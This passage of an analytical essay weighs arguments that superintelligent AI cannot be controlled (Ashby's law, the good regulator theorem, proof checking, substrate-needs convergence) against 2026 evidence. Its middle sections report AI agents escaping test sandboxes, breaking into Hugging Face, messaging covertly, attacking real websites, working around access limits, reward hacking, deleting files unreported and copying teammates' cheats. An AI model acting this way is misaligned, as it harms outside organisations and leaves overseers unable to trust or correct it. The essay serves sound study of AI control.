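The same LessWrong reader complained that Yampolskiy had dealt with two extreme cases and dismissed everything in between. Yampolskiy gives no separate proof for the middle cases, and a trade-off between control and safety is not enough to prove his conclusion. Suppose we score control (c) and safety (s) from 0 to 1, and the best designs anyone can build satisfy c² + s² = 1. More of one then means less of the other, but a design can still score 0.7 on both. That is enough if people need 0.7 on both, but not if they need 0.9. The conclusion depends on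 the shape of the curve and on how much of each people need, and Yampolskiy only sketches the curves.

The car under implicit control is a counterexample to the slogan. When the passenger asks it to stop, it stops at the first safe place, which both respects and protects the passenger. Respect and protection conflict only when someone gives an order that would harm them and insists on it after hearing why. Doctors face this conflict when a patient refuses treatment. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse an operation but do not let the same adult drive drunk. Either respect or protection gives way in each conflict, but the arrangement as a whole still provides a good deal of both.

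Yampolskiy sets out to show that safety and control cannot both be had with 100 per cent certainty, which is narrower than the claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable. He concedes that a compromise between them could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". For most technologies, a limited risk would be acceptable, but Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the paper, still maintains that there is no such thing as partial safety where human existence is at stake. Taken strictly, this standard would forbid anything with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction. It is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the argument about kinds of control does not support it.

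### Whose orders should the AI follow?

Malicious users pose a dilemma that does not depend on paradoxes. An AI that obeys everyone also obeys poisoners and fraudsters, but one that refuses them is deciding which orders to follow, so Yampolskiy argues that the rest of us have lost control of it too. He adds that people cannot attempt AI safety without first solving "human safety". He does see one consolation in that malicious people will not be able to exploit AI fully either if it is uncontrollable.

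The obvious reply to the dilemma is to divide control. Bank customers control their own money even though they cannot move other people's or switch off the checks for money laundering. Similarly, a developer can set the limits of an AI system, users can direct it within those limits, and legislators and courts can change the limits. Commercial chatbots already work roughly like this. The dilemma looks inescapable only if control means that each person has the final say over everything the system does.

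Divided control shows that the dilemma does not prove control impossible, but it is hard to put into practice. A toxicology student and a poisoner may type the same question, so any rule for answering it will turn away some honest users or help some dangerous ones. A better rule reduces both errors but does not eliminate either. The people who set the limits may also be malicious. A company could require two officers to approve any change to them. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were corrupt would be 1 in 10,000. Bribery, blackmail or a shared employer could make the true figure far higher.

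Divided control also works only if the AI stays within its limits, because it sets out whose orders count but can't make the AI follow them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the developer's layer of control.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy observes that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and he places the burden of proof on those who say it is. He says computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it.

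Plenty of research has gone ahead without such a check. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that people once called heavier-than-air flight impossible, and that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy's conclusion that no safe design for a superintelligence exists would therefore have to rule out every such method. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible.

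A burden of proof can also be a rule for action. Regulators require a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, without assuming that the drug is harmful. Yampolskiy's demand for proof is reasonable as such a rule for people who want to build a superintelligence, but it is not evidence that they would fail to control it.

Critics of the undecidability arguments say that engineers can choose a design they are able to verify. Yampolskiy answers that most AI researchers are not trying to. He points out that a leading conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, or 1 per cent. He roughly estimates that even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91 per cent chance that people will face an arbitrary system. But workshop attendance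 is a poor measure of how a company designs its products. He also treats everyone who did not attend as if they would pick a design at random.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Linda Linsefors, who also commented on the LessWrong summary, thought it focused on the paper's weakest parts and gave too little credit to the paper's survey of impossibility results from other fields. Two of those results come from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and directly concern whether a weaker controller can govern a stronger system.

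In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby describes regulation as a game. A disturber picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always get outcome a by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Ashby excludes tables in which an outcome appears twice in the same column, because one response would then deal with several disturbances and the game would be too easy.

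Now suppose there are eight disturbances and only four responses. Outcome a appears at most once in each column, so the regulator can produce it against at most four disturbances. The rest must lead to something else, so there must be at least two different outcomes. This is an instance of the law of requisite variety, which holds that the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

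The law seems to support the pessimist's view of AI. A superintelligence has more possible moves than the people who oversee it, so it should be able to produce outcomes they cannot prevent. Yampolskiy adds that a regulator with enough responses to cope with the real world would have to be a general creator of knowledge, and so would itself be uncontrollable.

The law is weaker than this because people do not have to answer every move separately. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version with a term for buffering, V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the base-2 logarithms of the numbers of outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is the variety that passive barriers absorb. With eight disturbances (3 bits), four responses (2 bits) and no barrier, at least 1 bit, or two outcomes, remains. A barrier that absorbs 1 bit lowers that minimum to one outcome. Ashby's example of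 a barrier is the tortoise's shell, which makes many kinds of blows and bites harmless without reacting to any of them. Containment works in the same way, since a computer with no network connection blocks every attack that needs a network.

Ashby also sets a puzzle about a butler who does not know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for the three possible guests. One response can cover two cases because the butler only has to please the guest. An off switch is an extreme example because, if it works, a single response stops the AI whatever it was doing.

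If the AI can disable the switch, the table changes. The law therefore implies that people will lose if they try to match a more capable system move for move, but it does not settle whether they have a single response that counters many moves. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes attempts to apply the law to institutions or whole nations as "more art than science". The same caution applies to a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, because nobody has listed the moves on either side.

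### Must a controller contain a model?

Yampolskiy also relies on a later theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy reasons that people cannot model a superintelligence, so they cannot control one. He argues elsewhere that anyone who could predict all its decisions would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

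The theorem concerns events in a system (S), the actions of a regulator (R) and the outcomes they produce together (Z). Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy measures unpredictability and is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, which means it always responds to the same event in the same way.

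To see why, suppose a regulator responds to the same event with either of two actions, and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would make the outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to an event only if the outcome stays the same, and the simplest optimal regulator always responds to an event in the same way.

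The word "model" therefore means very little here. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, writes that the theorem's original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. He considers its claim "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's structure. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes this verdict and gives the standard example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above it. The thermostat follows a fixed rule but contains no description of the weather. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. If a faulty heater keeps a room at 50 degrees all year, the room's temperature has zero entropy.

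Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem does not easily extend beyond its original setting. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its surroundings. Overseers need to respond correctly to the differences that matter, such as whether a proposed action is on a list of permitted ones, but neither theorem implies that they need a detailed model of how a superintelligence thinks.

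A less famous part of the 1970 paper is more worrying for AI. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that react to errors from those that react to the causes of errors. A cow's brain reacts to an error when it warms the body after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can respond before its temperature falls. A regulator that reacts only to errors can never prevent all of them, because it needs some errors to work. A government that tightens its rules after each accident is this kind of regulator. This approach is tolerable when accidents are small, but it fails if the first serious one is irreversible.

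### A simple checker and a stronger reasoner

Yampolskiy describes a catch-22 in which whatever controls a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and so would need a controller of its own, without end. As with Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors, the reply is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. AI systems now write proofs of hard theorems for Lean to check, and these proofs may be far longer than anyone could read carefully.

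A checker of this kind tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step does not. This takes no mathematical insight. In Ashby's terms, the checker has two responses, accept and reject, which are enough for any argument an AI could produce. Mathematicians do not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof.

People do have to know exactly what an AI has proved. Suppose it submitted a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement is short, but it rests on definitions, such as that of a prime number. The statement and its definitions are the formal specification, and people have to compare this specification with what they mean, because no proof checker can. If the definition of a prime mistakenly included every odd number, the conjecture would become trivial,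 since any even number n is the sum of 1 and the odd number n − 1. The checker would still certify a proof of this wrong statement.

Most of what people want from AI has no such specification. Nobody can write "run this hospital well" or "don't manipulate voters" in a form that a checker could apply. If people use a rough substitute, such as a target for waiting times, a capable system may meet the target in ways nobody wanted, and a more capable system can find more of those ways. A certificate also covers only the finished product, not what else the AI did while searching for the proof, such as whether it used computers without permission.

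Proof checking therefore refutes the general claim that only an equal can check a superior reasoner, but it only gives people control over which results they accept. People could extend that control by confining powerful AI to work whose results a simple program can check, such as proofs, chip layouts and software with a precise specification. This would make the AI much less useful. Yampolskiy himself recommends investigating a similar approach, using a collection of powerful but narrow systems, each easier to control than one general system.

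### Control over long periods

Yampolskiy concludes that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. Requiring control to be permanent adds a further difficulty. In earlier work, he proposed what he calls the Fundamental Thesis of Security, which states that every security system will eventually fail.

Whether this is true depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure is p₁ in the first year, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance that control lasts n years is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The table gives the result for three cases in which the first-year risk is 1 per cent.

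| Annual chance of failure | Survival after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 1%, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the risk is constant, control eventually fails. If the risk halves every year, the annual chances of failure add up to no more than 2 per cent, and control has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. In the middle row, the sum grows without limit, so control eventually fails, but it still has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million years. The thesis is therefore mathematically false, though it holds for any system whose risk never falls below some fixed level above zero.

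In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that proving stable control impossible would require showing that no AI can modify itself many times with "bounded low cumulative failure probability". Nobody has shown this, and nobody has shown that the risk of failure would fall quickly enough to keep the cumulative probability low. The risk might fall as engineers learn from mistakes and use trustworthy AI to design its successors, but it might rise if each generation were more capable and less familiar than the last, or if more organisations ran such systems. Some risks, such as war or sabotage, are unlikely to fall towards zero merely because the software improves.

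The table is also based on the assumption that every failure is final. If people could recover from nine failures in ten, a constant 1 per cent annual risk of failure would become a 0.1 per cent annual risk of permanent loss, and the chance of avoiding permanent loss for a century would be 90 per cent. Being able to restore control may therefore be as valuable as a tenfold reduction in failures. Yampolskiy similarly recommends that whatever path people choose should come with an "undo" button.

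### Substrate-needs convergence

Remmelt Ellen, co-author of the LessWrong summary, and Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, argue that the risk cannot be kept low indefinitely, whatever goals the AI starts with. Their argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, complements Bostrom's point that an AI would seek resources because they help with almost any goal. Ellen and Landry think a similar drift would occur without anyone or anything intending it.

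Their argument concerns machinery that maintains itself without human help, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machinery must keep making replacement parts. It also keeps learning, so its code changes.
2. The parts and the code therefore form a changing population, in which some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them to last or to be copied.
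3. Those variants become more common, as in biological evolution, whether or not they serve the system's original goals.
4. The conditions that favour hardware differ from those that people need. Human bodies work near room temperature, while chips tolerate a much wider range and factories need extreme heat and pressure to make them.
5. To stop the drift, the system would have to detect, model and correct the side effects of all its own parts. It can't, because there are far more physical interactions than any controller could track.
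6. The environment therefore shifts towards what the machinery needs, until people can no longer live in it.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so that cats eat them and the parasite reproduces. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, yet it does not notice or resist. Ellen expects selection to remove safeguards too, because a part that spends resources on protecting people would be at a disadvantage to one that does not.

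One critic replied that an aligned superintelligence in sole charge of the world would foresee this danger and prevent it. It could design its successor with enough error correction that the successor's code would almost never become corrupted before the end of the universe. Ellen answered that error correction at one level does not detect faults at a higher one. A computer can confirm that it has copied a program perfectly without detecting what the program will do to the world. That is correct, but perfect copying still matters because natural selection needs inherited variation. If copies never vary by accident, the only changes left are those the system makes by learning or on purpose, and it could test these before spreading them.

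The argument is weakest at its fifth step. A controller can hold an important quantity steady without tracking every interaction. A refrigerator keeps food cold without following individual molecules, and a system that monitored the temperature and composition of the air could notice a dangerous trend long before anyone suffocated. Ellen responds that countless other conditions matter too, and that nobody could list them all in advance. That may be true, but to show that the drift would outpace correction, Ellen and Landry would need to compare how fast harmful variants arise and spread with how fast a capable controller could find and remove them. They offer no such calculation. In the human body, control sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Cells compete and mutate all the time, and the body suppresses most of the dangerous ones for decades, but cancer still kills many people.

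Even if its other steps are right, the argument applies only to machinery that no longer depends on people. While human workers still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, variants that harm people also cut off their own supply of parts. The argument would then be a reason for people to keep running some essential stage of production themselves. They can do this without understanding how a superintelligence thinks, provided that competition does not push them to automate that stage too.

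## What does the conduct of today's AI systems show about control?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the arguments about controlling one rest on theory, but there is now plenty of evidence about weaker systems. In 2026 AI companies, testing firms and a British government institute published detailed accounts of AI agents that broke rules, cheated on tasks and attacked computers outside their test environments. Such incidents show that control is imperfect, but they don't show that a system is uncontrollable unless people also could not stop it or correct it afterwards.

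At the start of the year, Bengio and colleagues judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control that people would have no clear way to reverse. But they added that systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously, and that models more often distinguished tests from real use. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such a loss of control was. The most serious incidents came to light after the report was written.

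### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their usual refusals to write attack code and was running them in an isolated environment. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models got out, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own.

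The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Two models took part, but OpenAI found that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

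This intrusion belongs near the lower end of Apollo Research's severity scale because the victim ended it within days. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the test. Even so, they gained unauthorized access to help with a narrow task, which is a small instance of the resource-seeking that Bostrom predicted.

OpenAI had also missed chances to prevent the intrusion. In May its agents had used the package registry, the component through which they later escaped, to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes evidence that training may have made matters worse. In one run, the agents became increasingly inclined to find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. OpenAI could have investigated the outage or changed the training with its existing means. The intrusion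 is therefore evidence that control was imperfect, partly because of how people responded to warnings.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI afterwards adopted new safety practices and slowed the release of its next model, Astra, whose hacking ability it considered potentially critical. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

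### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A human tester who believed the same instructions might have attacked the same systems, so the fault seems at first to lie with whoever set up the tests.

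Anthropic tested this explanation by rewriting parts of a transcript to make the simulation story harder to believe. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely, so the mistaken belief does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic also found that the models never strayed from their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and never hid what they had done.

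In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A milder version did appear in ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case on real websites and systems, some of them run by US government agencies:

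- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.
- It worked around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get round limits on its own web tool.

Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and rated these cases as much less severe than the earlier ones. They arose in work such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. Most were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, or working around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence is hard to train away because customers want it. An agent that gave up at the first broken link would be useless, so the model has to learn which obstacles are accidental and which are meant to keep it out.

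In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures contain the model, and they work only because people still decide what it can reach. The October cases therefore support the view that AI is imperfectly controlled, but not that it is uncontrollable.

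Evidence from outside the laboratories is much less reliable. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4 per cent) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did what they asked. The collection shows that such failures reach ordinary users, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

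### How often do agents cheat?

Controlled tests can measure how often a behavior occurs. The security company Gray Swan publishes a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tests measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the scorer. In an example Faisal gives, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

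The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan had tested 20 models by early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
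| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate in the table is nearly eighty times the lowest. The strongest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least. If cheating were an unavoidable result of building capable agents, they should cheat about as often as other leading developers' models, or more often. Rates also differ within companies. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. The most likely explanation is that developers can change this behaviour considerably when they try. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Three months later, a model of the same name had the best score in the table.

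Another possible explanation is that a more capable model cheats less because it can do the task honestly, in which case it might cheat again on harder work. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats as a limit on what such tests can show. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but they can still train on similar ones.

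Other tests had worse results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when UK AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs. AISI regards such figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A model can therefore represent a rule correctly and still break it, so teaching it the rules does not ensure that it follows them.

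Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating on average, but can make some models cheat more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more.

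### A low rate over millions of runs

An agent that cheats on 0.8 per cent of runs would be expected to cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs. The measured rates are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which would mean 12,000 to 78,000 cheats in a million runs of similar tasks.

Most of these cheats would be trivial, so the risk depends on the cheating rate multiplied by the harm per cheat. If one cheat in a thousand caused serious damage, GPT-6.2 Astra would cause about eight serious accidents in a million runs. That might be acceptable for office work, where people can restore files and correct accounts, but not for running a power grid. AISI points out that harm can grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because a more capable model can do more damage each time.

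Small cheats may also be a symptom of something worse, as Cawley (2026) argues in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal mentions some evidence for this, research that Anthropic published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. The rate at which models cheat on office tasks may therefore give some indication of how they behave in settings that nobody can test safely, though nobody has established how closely the two are related.

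Estimates of how often rare, serious events happen depend heavily on what one counts. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 9 of 43 AISI runs, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's first search of its own records found three serious incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found four, or one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts were of tasks that gave Claude little opportunity to attack anyone. The 21 per cent figure is the best guide to what happens when a capable model has a hacking task, an internet connection and no safeguards, while one in 120 million is closer to the overall frequency in Anthropic's own testing and training.

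A low count also means little if searches miss incidents. The first search missed one from January 2026, which Anthropic identified only in August. People cannot correct a failure they have not noticed, so during those seven months, keeping control depended on the failure being small.

### Why do teams of agents behave worse?

Multiplying a rate by a number of runs assumes that each agent behaves as it does alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and two studies from November 2026 found that agents behave differently when they work together.

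*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied cooperative teams of AI agents on software and consulting tasks. Although each agent had received alignment training, the teams acted less safely than single agents. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Much of the gap in safety came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

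Two ordinary management practices helped, naming one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the whole team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, perhaps because they add discussion without making anyone responsible. This is encouraging for control, because the fault lay in how people had organised the agents and could be corrected without retraining a model. But it also means that a developer who has tested one agent thoroughly still doesn't know how fifty of them will behave together.

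In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads among AI agents, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

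Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The habit also carried over to new problems. When given one with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of agents that had seen an empty record. The instructions encouraged cheating by tying acceptance to the visible tests, so the percentages may be lower elsewhere. But the experiments show a weakness in the usual safeguard, because an overseer who catches a cheat also has to keep other agents from seeing it. Vaid's results do not suggest that people are unable to do that.

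### Looking inside the models

If developers could read a model's intentions directly, they would depend less on counting failures. Interpretability is the attempt to do this by studying the activity inside a neural network. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into comprehensible parts. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

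Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. They have had more success translating its internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases monitors of its working systems on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. After an incident, the tools can also help investigators, who often need to work out what the model was responding to when it acted.

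Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey says this makes better tools for examining models' internals urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the evidence from 2026, this comes closest to supporting the pessimists, because greater capability itself weakens a method of control. It is unknown whether the tools for examining internals will improve faster than the written reasoning deteriorates.

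Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, was harsher about the field. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks nobody can yet align AI dependably and that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The cheating rates fit this view, since existing methods can cut a rate from 14 per cent to 4 but none can guarantee zero.

### The models that companies have not released

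Public tests do not cover the most capable systems. More than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The sources said these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

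An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

This account is testimony unsupported by published measurements. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But they have seen systems that outsiders have not, and Anthropic conceded in its reply that the hardest safety work is still to come. If the account is right, it is strong evidence that present methods are inadequate for the next generation of models. It does not show that the models are uncontrollable in the full sense, because the companies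 can still decide whether to run, release or delete them. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit first, so they doubt the companies as much as the technology.

### From present models to superintelligence

Findings about present models could make a superintelligence seem easier to control than it would be. People regained control in each of the 2026 incidents, but only afterwards, by shutting agents out, switching off internet access and changing the training. Conant and Ashby called this reacting to errors. It works only if people can see and reverse the failures, and they might be unable to do either with a system much more capable than they are. One researcher Mills interviewed expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many present safeguards would then stop working.

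Success on known tests may also fail to carry over to new situations. In earlier experiments, models resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, but in new experiments described on its Alignment Science Blog, agents failed in other ways, such as altering records, hiding a change to a program or mislabelling a transcript. Software engineers also find new faults after repairing old ones, and their programs still improve. The comparison holds only while people can discover the remaining faults in use without unacceptable harm.

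The same findings could overstate the danger. The worst incidents happened in tests where models were told to hack, with the usual safeguards reduced or absent, and several depended on mistakes in the test set-up. They don't show how a model behaves with all its safeguards in place. Some of the bad behaviour probably came from rewards that developers chose and can change. Better AI also makes oversight easier. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those faster than any human team could have. Future systems might also have a different design that removes some of today's weaknesses or introduces new ones.

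The trend as models improve would be more informative about a superintelligence than any single incident. The case for eventual control gets stronger if serious failures become rarer with each generation, including in situations that the models do not recognise as tests. But if developers keep lowering the measured failure rates while becoming less able to see what the models are doing, the low rates will be weaker evidence of control each year. At the end of 2026 there was evidence for both trends, since the newest models cheated least on Gray Swan's test and also wrote down less of their reasoning.

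## Can law and restricted access keep powerful AI out of harmful hands?

Even if one company learned to control its own AI completely, people elsewhere could still build or release a system that nobody controls. Yampolskiy quotes a theorem with two proofs to support this proliferation version of the control claim. The theorem concerns the global control problem of keeping every advanced AI in the world under human control. The reasoning is that a single exception could threaten everyone.

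### The global control problem

In the first proof, someone removes the safety properties from a program already proved safe and releases the altered copy. In the second, the safe program, P, remains unaltered. Another group independently discovers K, a program that is about as capable as P but has no safety properties, and irreversibly distributes it.

The second proof is harder to rebut because no amount of security around P would prevent the outcome it describes. But neither proof shows how many people have a dangerous system and want to give it away. People who use an AI through a company's website receive its answers but not the program itself, so they cannot alter it. K can exist only if some group had enough money, chips and skill to build it.

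Suppose n groups hold or could build such a system, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous version in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95 per cent for 5 groups, 82 per cent for 20 and 0.7 per cent for 500. The theorem's conclusion is therefore nearly certain if the capability is cheap and common, but not if few groups have it. Law and restricted access can reduce both the number of groups and each group's chance of a release. With 20 groups, cutting each one's chance from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise the chance of a year without a release from 82 to 98 per cent.

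### How capability spreads

Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is the fastest way to spread it from a few holders to many. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Users gain a model they can run privately, adapt to their own work and keep indefinitely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, cites speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

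Theft has the same result without the developer's consent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. At 1 megabit per second it would take three months, so a developer can slow a thief by limiting the traffic that leaves the machines holding the weights.

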